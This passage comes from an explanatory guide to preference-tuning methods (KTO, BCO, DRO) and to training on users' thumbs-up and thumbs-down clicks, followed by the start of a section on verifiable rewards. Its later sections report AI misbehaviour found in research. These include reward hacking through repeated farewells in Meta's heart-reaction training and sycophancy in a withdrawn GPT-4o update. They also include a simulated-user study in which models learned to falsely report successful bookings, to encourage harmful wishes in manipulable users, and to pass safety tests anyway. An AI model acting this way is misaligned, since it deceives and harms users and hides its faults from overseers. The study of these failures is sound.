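Suppose further training raises the good reply's gain to +5 but also moves the policy so far from the reference model that $z_0$ rises to 3. The gain still exceeds $z_0$ by 2, so the loss is still 0.450. To lower the loss, the policy must make the good reply more likely without drifting as much elsewhere, which requires learning what makes the reply good.

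Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. Instead, the program pairs each prompt with the response from the next record in the small group of records it processes together. For the company's data, it might compute the gain of the reply about deleted dashboards as an answer to the question about CSV exports. If three such mismatches have gains of 2.5, −0.5 and 1.0, then $z_0$ is their average, 1. The program replaces a negative average with zero, since a KL divergence cannot be negative, and treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. It doesn't use correctly matched responses because developers often selected them for being especially good or bad, which makes their gains unusually large.

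The resulting estimate of the divergence is biased, but using it improves performance. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed $z_0$ at zero instead, a model's score fell from 53.5 to 49.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 52.6 to 49.0 on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. They consider zero acceptable if the model has just had SFT on the same good responses, since the estimate then soon approaches zero.

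The KTO loss also differs between the two results in the DPO example that had the same DPO loss. With $z_0$ at 0, a preferred response that gains 2 nats has a loss of 0.450, and one that loses 4 nats has a loss of 0.599, which is higher than at the start. Likelihood displacement therefore raises the loss on the displaced response. But KTO does not rule it out, because the total loss for both responses still falls from 1 to 0.876 in the first result and to 0.888 in the second.

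### Weights and settings

If one label is much more common than the other, it dominates the average loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. For the company's 2,000 good and 500 bad labels, with the good weight at 1, the ratio is $2000/(500\,\lambda_U) = 4/\lambda_U$, so the bad weight should lie between 2.67 and 4. The range comes from trial and error. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on one mixture of datasets, which would mean a bad weight of 3 for the company, while equal totals worked best on UltraFeedback, which would mean 4. If avoiding bad replies matters more than producing good ones, as with toxic language, they suggest going below a ratio of 1, so the company's bad weight would exceed 4.

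Results can change sharply even inside the recommended range. On UltraFeedback, with equal numbers of good and bad examples, raising the good weight from 1 to 1.33 lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 45.4 and left GSM8K almost unchanged. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse drop. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with a variant of KTO that also labels individual functions. Good function labels were about 2.5 times as common as bad ones, so they tried a weight of 2.5 on failing programs. The pass rate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 12.7% to 4.9%. They suspect that the imbalance only reflected a strong model that usually succeeds, and that the heavier weight made training focus too much on avoiding failures. The company would do well to train once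 with equal weights and once or twice inside the range, then compare the results on its own test questions.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects the result more than any other setting. The best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO. For models of about 8 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with a DPO default of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the gains of good and bad responses both fall during training, the rate is probably too high. A $\beta$ of 0.1 suits most cases, but they recommend 0.01 to 0.1 for a model that has already had SFT on the same data, and 0.1 to 0.5 for one that is already strong from earlier post-training.

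KTO can run on good labels alone, but its results are then similar to those of SFT. In one such test, KTO averaged 31.1 over six benchmarks and SFT averaged 29.7. Most of KTO's advantage over SFT therefore depends on having some bad examples, so the company should keep all 500 of its thumbs-down replies.

### Mislabeled and difficult examples

KTO and DPO differ most in how they treat an example that the policy currently gets badly wrong. The size of a DPO training step is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which approaches 1 for such an example. The size of a KTO step is proportional to $\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u$ is $\beta$ times how far the log-ratio of policy to reference probability is above $z_0$ for a good example, or below $z_0$ for a bad one. This product peaks at 0.25 when $u = 0$ and approaches zero when $u$ is very positive or very negative, so KTO learns little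 from an example that the policy gets badly wrong.

| $u$ for KTO, or margin for DPO | Policy's current view of the example | KTO step | DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | Badly wrong | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | Wrong | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | Undecided | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | Right | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 | Clearly right | 0.018 | 0.018 |

DPO and KTO both learn almost nothing from examples that the policy already gets right. On examples it gets badly wrong, DPO makes its largest updates, while KTO makes almost none.

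This helps when the label is a mistake. Suppose a customer clicks thumbs up on a reply with false instructions. As the policy learns from the correct replies, the false one becomes less likely and its gain falls. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, a gain of −40 puts $u$ at −4, and a 400-token reply reaches that gain if each token becomes about 10% less likely on average. By then, KTO's updates do little to make the false reply more likely again. This protection develops only during training, because at the first step every $u$ is 0 and a wrong label has as much influence as a right one.

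The same fading can make KTO underfit, so that the policy fails to learn something the data contain. If most of the company's products export reports one way and a single product does it differently, learning the common answer may lower the probability of the correct reply for the exception. The KTO loss then treats that reply like a mislabeled one. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller $\beta$, which widens the steep part of the curve, and more passes through the data.

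*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also compares the methods on contradictory preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model considered B more than 58 times as likely as A, the trained policy still favors B, the minority's choice. KTO with equal weights keeps raising A's odds at every step. DPO also moves toward A from the start but then stops, as the KL penalty in its objective requires, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The paper acknowledges a drawback of KTO's behavior, which is that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

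Based on this analysis, they recommend KTO for data already labeled good or bad, especially if one label is much rarer. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to do better when the data contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better when the data contain a lot of both. They believe most public preference datasets are noisy enough to favor KTO.

### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues turned to binary labels after a much cruder method did surprisingly well. They ran an offline version of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, giving every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. It matched DPO on six of seven models and fell behind only on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters.

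They then trained the same seven models, from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, with KTO, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with responses from the dataset. After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on the three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the four Pythia models. Without SFT, DPO also produced rambling answers that continued into invented conversations, but KTO did not.

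Two further experiments compared split pairs with data closer to real ratings. One version kept only one response to each prompt, so no pairs remained.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | KTO, split pairs | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after training on UltraFeedback | Zephyr-β-SFT (7B) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, same training | Zephyr-β-SFT (7B) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
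| Win rate against OpenAssistant replies, judged by GPT-4 | Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 65.2 | 63.1 |

KTO kept most of its lead even with half as much UltraFeedback data and 72% less OpenAssistant data. On OpenAssistant, GPT-4's verdicts do not clearly separate the methods, because the margins of error are about 3.6 points. Human judges favored KTO more clearly, preferring the model's answer to the dataset's reply in 72.9% of cases for KTO with split pairs and 62.1% for DPO. KTO's gains were uneven across tests. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored within a point of DPO on general knowledge and on code, and lower than DPO on a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 against 36.5).

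To test unbalanced data, the researchers split a set of preference pairs into good and bad examples, then discarded up to 90% of the good ones, leaving as few as one for every ten bad ones. They raised the weight on good examples to 13.33 to compensate. A Llama-7B model trained on the remaining examples still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

These experiments only partly imitate unpaired data. Every label came from a comparison or ranking of responses, so "good" meant better than an alternative. The good and bad examples also covered the same kinds of prompts. In a real support chat, customers may vote up replies to easy questions and vote down replies to hard ones, and the model could then confuse the topic with the quality of the answer.

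### Later comparisons

Other groups have found smaller and less consistent differences. Nechnech and colleagues compared the methods on code, where tests supply the labels. Their models wrote eight programs for each task, and the researchers kept at most one that passed and one that failed. DPO used the tasks that had both. KTO used the same programs as separate examples, plus those from tasks with only a pass or only a failure. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

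| Model | BigCodeBench Hard, DPO | BigCodeBench Hard, KTO | LiveCodeBench, DPO | LiveCodeBench, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.9 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |

KTO is ahead in four comparisons, DPO in two, and two are ties, with no gap above 0.7 points. When the group repeated the KTO training of the 3B model with three random seeds, its scores varied by about half a point, so the comparison is effectively a draw. DPO showed no advantage, although the original advice would favor it here because test results are much less noisy than human opinions. However, KTO had some extra data.

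More detailed labels made a larger difference than the choice between the two methods. The function-level variant of KTO labels each function in a program as well as the whole program, so a correct function in a failing program still counts as good. It raised the 3B model's average over three seeds from 11.3% to 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard and from 10.9% to 12.3% on LiveCodeBench.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of prompt and tested them on another. They made all their KTO labels by splitting preference pairs. KTO's clearest success was in safety, where the training prompts concerned cybercrime and the new ones violence. Without SFT, OLMo-3-7B gave safe answers to 76.5% of the violence prompts after KTO and 58.1% after DPO. Much of this lead depended on skipping SFT.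 When the models first went through SFT on examples from both domains, both methods scored roughly 65% on the new prompts.

In another of their safety tests, OLMo-3-7B scored 95.6% on the violence prompts after learning from a stronger model's answers. Further training on pairs built from those answers lowered the score to 63.1% with DPO but kept it above 95% with KTO.

Summarization showed the opposite result. After SFT and preference training on Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit with DPO and 81.1% with KTO. On news articles it won 58.1% and 51.1%, a drop of about 30 points for both methods. Without SFT, KTO's drop grew to 38 points. The methods differed little on question answering. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that suitable data from the new domain usually matter more than the choice of method.

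The least favorable result for KTO comes from *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024), which presents a competing method. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did. Every method used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is twice the usual DPO default but a fifth of what KTO's developers recommend for 8B models, so some of the gap may come from the learning rate.

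Together, the later studies suggest that a developer with only separate labels can often get results close to those of DPO. They do not show a general lead anywhere near the 13.5 points found on GSM8K. None of these experiments used ratings from real users, whose clicks may reflect more than the quality of the reply.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) is Jung and colleagues' alternative for good and bad labels. It treats the implicit reward, $\beta\,g_\theta(y)$, as the score of a classifier that predicts whether a response has a good label. The loss is

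$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta g_\theta(y)-\delta\big) \;\text{ for a good response}, \qquad -\log\sigma\big(\delta-\beta g_\theta(y)\big) \;\text{ for a bad one}$$

where $\delta$ is halfway between the average implicit rewards of the good and the bad examples.

The connection with DPO takes one line of algebra. Let $a = \beta g_\theta(y_w) - \delta$ for a good response and $b = \delta - \beta g_\theta(y_l)$ for a bad response to the same prompt. Their sum $a+b$ is the DPO margin, and

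$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} \;>\; 1 + e^{-(a+b)}$$

Taking logarithms shows that the sum of the two classifier losses always exceeds the DPO loss. Lowering this sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though each term can be computed without the other response. The shift $\delta$ keeps the extra terms $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$ small.

The argument assumes that good and bad labels come from the same mix of prompts. If an assistant writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will be on writing and most thumbs-down labels on code. BCO corrects for this with a small second classifier that estimates, from the prompt alone, how likely the label is to be good. It then weights each bad example by the probability of a good label divided by the probability of a bad one. A disliked reply gets a weight of 4 if its prompt has an 80% chance of a good label,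 and 0.25 if the chance is 20%. The correction therefore gives complaints the least weight where customers complain most, which may be where the company most wants to improve.

To imitate user ratings, Jung and colleagues took UltraFeedback responses written by a single model and marked those with the top helpfulness score as good and the rest as bad. They built three datasets this way, each from a different model, and trained two other models on each. Matching the prompts helped in all six cases. KTO did not improve the smaller model, StableLM-2-1.6B, on two of the three datasets. On one dataset, that model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 12.2% with the plain classifier loss, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with prompt matching and 16.2% with both. This is the closest of these experiments to the company's situation, but the same caveat about KTO's learning rate applies.

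BCO's gradient does not fade on examples that look badly wrong. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) counts this as an advantage because such examples still contribute to training. But it also means BCO lacks KTO's protection against wrong labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier tried a similar logarithmic loss in KTO, which lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points. The two groups disagree about which loss works better, but they used different models and data. BCO seems most worth trying when the labels are fairly reliable but the good and bad examples cover different topics.

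### Direct Reward Optimization

Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) suits responses with numerical scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, and can also treat a thumbs up as 1 and a thumbs down as 0. It starts from DPO's formula for the reward, in which the prompt's term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, cancels between the two responses in a pair. With a single response the term remains, so Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network, $V(x)$, to estimate it. The policy and this network together minimize

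$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\, g_\theta(y)\big)^2$$

In the earlier example with two responses and $\beta = 1$, the loss for the better response is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.62 - 0.38)^2 = 0$. $V(x)$ reflects how well responses to a prompt usually score, so a thumbs up on an easy question, where nearly every reply earns one, changes the policy little, while a thumbs down changes it a lot. KTO doesn't adjust for each prompt in this way, because it uses one reference point for all the prompts in a batch.

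Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback scores. An AI judge preferred DRO's answers to KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. They tried three values of $\beta$ for KTO and kept the best, which makes the test fairer. But KTO used only whether each score was above or below its batch average, while DRO used the scores themselves. The result is better evidence for using detailed scores when they exist than for choosing DRO when the data are only thumbs up or thumbs down.

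DRO also requires training a second network for $V(x)$, separate from the policy. When the two shared a network, the win rate over the starting model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%. The gradient of the squared loss grows as an example gets further from its target, so a mislabeled reply can change the policy a lot, whereas under KTO it has little effect.

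## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from real users

In the experiments with KTO, BCO and DRO, the researchers had a judgment for every response they wanted to use. The company's 2,500 ratings come only from customers who chose to click. The ratings therefore depend on which replies customers chose to rate as well as which ones they liked, and the company wants the model to learn only what customers liked.

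### Who clicks, and when

Users rarely give ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for software developers, 372 people had about 36,000 exchanges with it over nine weeks and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of the reports the tools produced. At a rate of 0.6%, the company would need about 417,000 replies to collect its 2,500 ratings.

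The users who click are not a random sample. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), users rate a reply because it delighted them or, far more often, because something broke. The paper cites a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its output was good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. That gap would arise if dissatisfied users clicked about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones. The company's ratings are 80% positive, but the share of all replies that are good would be about 92% if unhappy customers are three times as likely to click as happy ones, and only 57% if the reverse is true.

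A steady difference of this kind does little harm to training, because it changes the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down, which the weights in the KTO loss can offset. Training suffers when the chance of a click also depends on the topic, the customer or the tone of the reply, because the model may then learn those instead of quality.

The design of the page also affects who responds. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 products that ask for ratings and reported hard-to-find buttons and unclear labels. If customers notice a button only when they want to complain, most of the ratings it collects will be negative.

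Feedback also depends on when users give it. Users who comment in the chat itself mostly do so when they are unhappy, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found these complaints concentrated in later messages, with praise rare throughout. Users also rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They flagged those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting a message to an ex-partner. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average, but the share was well below average where a user had already acted on the assistant's words or adopted its judgment, often with signs of regret. It stayed above average where users had come to believe something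 false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

### Why a missing click is not a bad mark

Users rate few replies, and counting every unrated one as a failure would be a mistake. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a response but has no reason to copy it. A missing click is therefore not a definite negative example, and users click on some kinds of response more readily than others.

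Meta's 2022 chatbot BlenderBot 3 shows how large the error would be. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge messages without relying on the users' reactions.

| User's reaction | Messages that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down, other reason | 70.5% |
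| Thumbs down, nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down, inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down, off topic | 38.4% |

Labeling the unrated messages as bad would have been wrong more than four times out of five. The thumbs-down ratings are doubtful too, since crowdworkers approved of about half the messages that received one. Some of the users who gave a thumbs-down were probably careless or hostile, as about 30% of people in the study were trying to provoke the bot or sending it toxic messages. Others may have known something the crowdworkers did not. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that when a model could fix a problem only because a user had pointed it out, AI judges often preferred the version without the fix.

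Xu and colleagues also tried several ways of training on these ratings. Using the clicks directly as good and bad examples for a 3-billion-parameter model produced no significant gain, even with about 94,000 clicks, nearly 40 times the company's 2,500. Training a classifier on the clicks and using it to label all the bot's messages worked better. The share of the new model's responses that passed an automatic quality check rose from 83.3% to 89.5%, and to 90.4% when the classifier was also trained on crowdworkers' labels and safety data. The check was itself a classifier trained partly on the same clicks, so these figures probably overstate the improvement. Training directly on the clicks did not use KTO's loss function, but the result still suggests that 2,500 raw ratings may not help much.

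### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of training on clicks. It covers the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press on a message to add a heart. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts had the strongest correlation with users coming back. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% better odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This correlation may exist simply because people who give hearts like chatbots more.

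The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the proportion of messages with hearts to 10% and labeled all messages without one 0. This labeling is legitimate for predicting clicks, because the data record exactly which messages got a heart. It becomes risky when the predicted chance of a heart is used in training as a measure of quality. The classifier was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely reward.

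The classifier predicted clicks on the heart very well. The team computed its average score on the same 10,000 prompts for each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, then compared these scores with changes in how often real users clicked the heart when they tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. But none of those versions had been trained on the classifier's score, so the test could not show what would happen when a model was.

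Next, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They fixed the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
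| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the gains amount to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the interval treats all prompts as independent although one person may send many. If the helpfulness scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a drop of 0.25 means that the original model's answer would beat the most heavily trained model's about 56% of the time.

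The sign-offs explain part of the gain in hearts. Users often add a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have one. The trained models became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, mostly when the user's message was unclear. The researchers didn't see this repetition at the lower weight, though "bye" had already become nearly three times as common.

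This is reward hacking, even though the classifier correctly predicted that real users would give more hearts. A team can therefore accurately model its customers' clicks and still train its assistant to do the wrong thing. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they did not test this.

One experiment tested whether separate ratings can teach a classifier to compare two answers to the same prompt. Researchers took annotators' pairs, kept one response from each, and trained the classifier on the resulting good and bad labels. Its accuracy at picking the better answer was only about 3% lower than with the pairs intact, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. The form of the feedback thus made little difference to accuracy, at least when careful annotators provided it.

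### Ranking with clicks in CharacterFlywheel

Another Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion about user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from annotators' comparisons. The team also trained classifiers to predict hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

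Classifiers trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks showed four biases. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and click on the final answer, so the thumbs-up classifier favored long answers over useful questions. Many clicks come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good-nights, which made flattery look valuable. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict ratings from the activity without assessing the reply. The classifiers also gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest response.

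BCO corrects for different mixes of prompts in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which addresses the difference between activities. Neither this correction nor KTO's weights distinguish a thumbs up for a correct answer from one for a pleasant farewell.

The team's worst release, version 12, had a somewhat different cause. During reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on user conversations came to score the new version above the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, the number of people engaging hardly changed (+0.05%), and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying the policy had begun to produce responses that the reward model scored unreliably, so its scores rose while the product got worse. They now try to keep a new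 version's win rate under the reward model near 60% and treat anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

After that failure, and because of the four biases, they stopped considering user signals as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and kept only the predictions of a thumbs up and of a continued conversation, as extra scores for ranking several sampled responses before SFT. Ranking limits how far the policy can move in one round, since it can only choose among responses that existing models write, but the changes can add up over repeated rounds. The heart-reaction training also picked the best of four samples, over about 10,000 steps, so the protection depends on giving clicks a minor role and checking the model between rounds.

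### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout ended. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users.

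Besides the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the GPT‑4o update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought it had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's statement from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

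OpenAI's account is more definite about why nobody stopped the release. Offline tests looked good, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small trial with real users, which went well. Such trials rely partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of data that the update had added to training, so a model that learns to please raters will tend to do well in them. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says that problems with a model's behavior can now block a launch even when trials with users look good.

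### Repeated KTO on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model trains repeatedly on user ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the conversations. In each round, the current model talked with these simulated users. The researchers automatically labeled conversations with especially high ratings as good and those with especially low ratings as bad, then trained the model on those labels with KTO. The next round used conversations with the new model.

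The researchers built four settings in which bad behavior could earn good ratings, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because the user could not see the error. It agreed with extreme political views and played down the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful. In therapy-like chats, it encouraged drug use or violence if the user wanted to hear that.

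At first, every simulated user rewarded such behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the team repeated that experiment with a mix of manipulable users and users who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to recognize them from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else properly. Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

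Two attempts to reduce the harmful behavior had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, reduced it only a little. The models scored better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so they looked safer than they were. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but none of the four versions of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model trained on filtered data stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk customers out of booking, which the filter often missed.

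The experiment shows that a small minority's ratings can shape how a model treats that minority, and that an average over all users can hide the effect. It cannot show how often this would happen with real customers, because the researchers invented the scenarios and the users' tastes.

### The feedback or the training method

Williams and colleagues argue that the root cause is imperfect feedback, not KTO. They expect other methods to produce the same behavior, and stronger methods to produce it more effectively. In preliminary experiments, they got similar results from a method that repeatedly trains on the model's best-rated responses.

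In cases at Meta and OpenAI, model behavior shifted toward what users reward at the moment of clicking. Warm sign-offs appeared at Meta under training on the best of four samples, and the GPT-4o update, which used reinforcement learning with several rewards, shifted the model toward agreement. Neither case involved KTO, but KTO has no special defense against this problem. It can tolerate a few stray clicks, but if thousands of customers reward flattery, their labels are consistent and look like the normal pattern.

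The feedback determines which faults training can reward, but the strength and number of training rounds affect how severe those faults become. Tripling the weight on hearts turned occasional farewells into visible reward hacking, and version 12 of CharacterFlywheel failed because training over-optimized the policy against a reward model.

The company's plan differs from all of these cases because it would run KTO once on old ratings. The model could learn a bias already in the 2,500 labels. Unlike in the simulated experiment, though, it could not try new tricks on customers and learn from their reactions. That should make a single run safer, but none of these studies tested one on real thumbs data. If the company collects ratings of the new model's responses and trains on them, it will be running the loop Williams and colleagues studied.

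### Checks before training on clicks

The company can learn a good deal from its ratings before it trains anything.

1. Compare the rated replies with a random sample of unrated ones by topic, customer, length and place in the conversation. Where rated replies differ sharply, collect annotator labels for the missing kinds. Leave unrated replies out of the KTO data.
2. Ask annotators to judge replies without seeing the customers' ratings, including all 500 with a thumbs down, 500 with a thumbs up and 500 with neither. Samples of this size can reliably detect a gap as small as the seven points between liked and unrated messages in BlenderBot 3. Someone who knows the product should read the disagreements, since the customer may be right.
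3. Train a small classifier to predict the rating from the customer's question alone. If it does nearly as well as one that also reads the reply, the ratings mostly reflect the topic. BCO's weighting or separate targets for each topic may then help.
4. Count farewells, apologies, praise, exclamation marks and agreement in replies with each kind of rating. A simple count would have revealed the link between "bye" and hearts before training began.
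5. Check how many ratings come from each customer, and limit the influence of the most active ones. Xu and colleagues dropped users whose ratings often disagreed with a classifier's predictions, which raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. That filter can also remove customers with unusual but legitimate needs.
6. Before training, write tests that do not depend on clicks and decide which results would stop a release. For a support assistant, these might cover factual accuracy, false claims that an action succeeded, agreement with a customer who is wrong, and whether the customer had to ask again. Include prompts from the training data and report results for small groups of customers separately, because general benchmarks missed the targeted behavior in the simulated study.

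If the ratings fail the second or third check, the company can still use the thumbs-down replies to find problems and pay annotators to label those conversations. If the ratings pass both, the company can start cautiously with a single KTO run, followed by the tests from the sixth check and a small trial that is not decided by the share of thumbs up.

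## Learning from outcomes a program can check

A program can score the model's queries on the company's 1,000 tasks, so the company needs neither annotators nor customers' clicks for them. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model can attempt each task many times and learn from its attempts. GRPO uses both the failures and the successes, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses only the successes.

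### Kinds of checker

| Checker | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer equals a known one | A math problem whose answer is 36 |
| Unit tests | A program gives the expected output for chosen inputs | A sorting function, run on ten lists |
| Proof checker | Every step of a proof in a formal language follows from earlier ones | A theorem written for the proof checker Lean |
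| Format rule | The response has the required layout | The last line must read "Answer:" and a number |

In *What is RLVR?*, Kyars also counts tools and agent environments as sources of checkable rewards. The company's checker runs code and then matches an answer.

Some checkers are easier to pass by luck than others. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that guesses almost never pass a full set of unit tests, but faulty reasoning can still produce the right answer to a math problem. To check how often this happened, they read the correct responses to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct response with sound reasoning.

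A checker must also find the answer in the text. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) first used a rule that required an exact answer line and rejected answers in boldface. Among 49,600 responses, this rule marked 3,326 correct answers wrong. The model had correctly answered almost a quarter of the problems that had looked hard, but in a format the rule rejected. A more tolerant rule cut the share of responses with no usable answer from 37.1% to 0.9%. The company should read a sample of rejected queries before it trains on the checker's results.

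The score is usually 1 or 0, but developers can combine several checks. In a worked example from OpenAI, half the score comes from matching a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half from another model's rating of the explanation. Such a rating is a judgment rather than a check. Bad work can pass even strict checks.

### GRPO step by step

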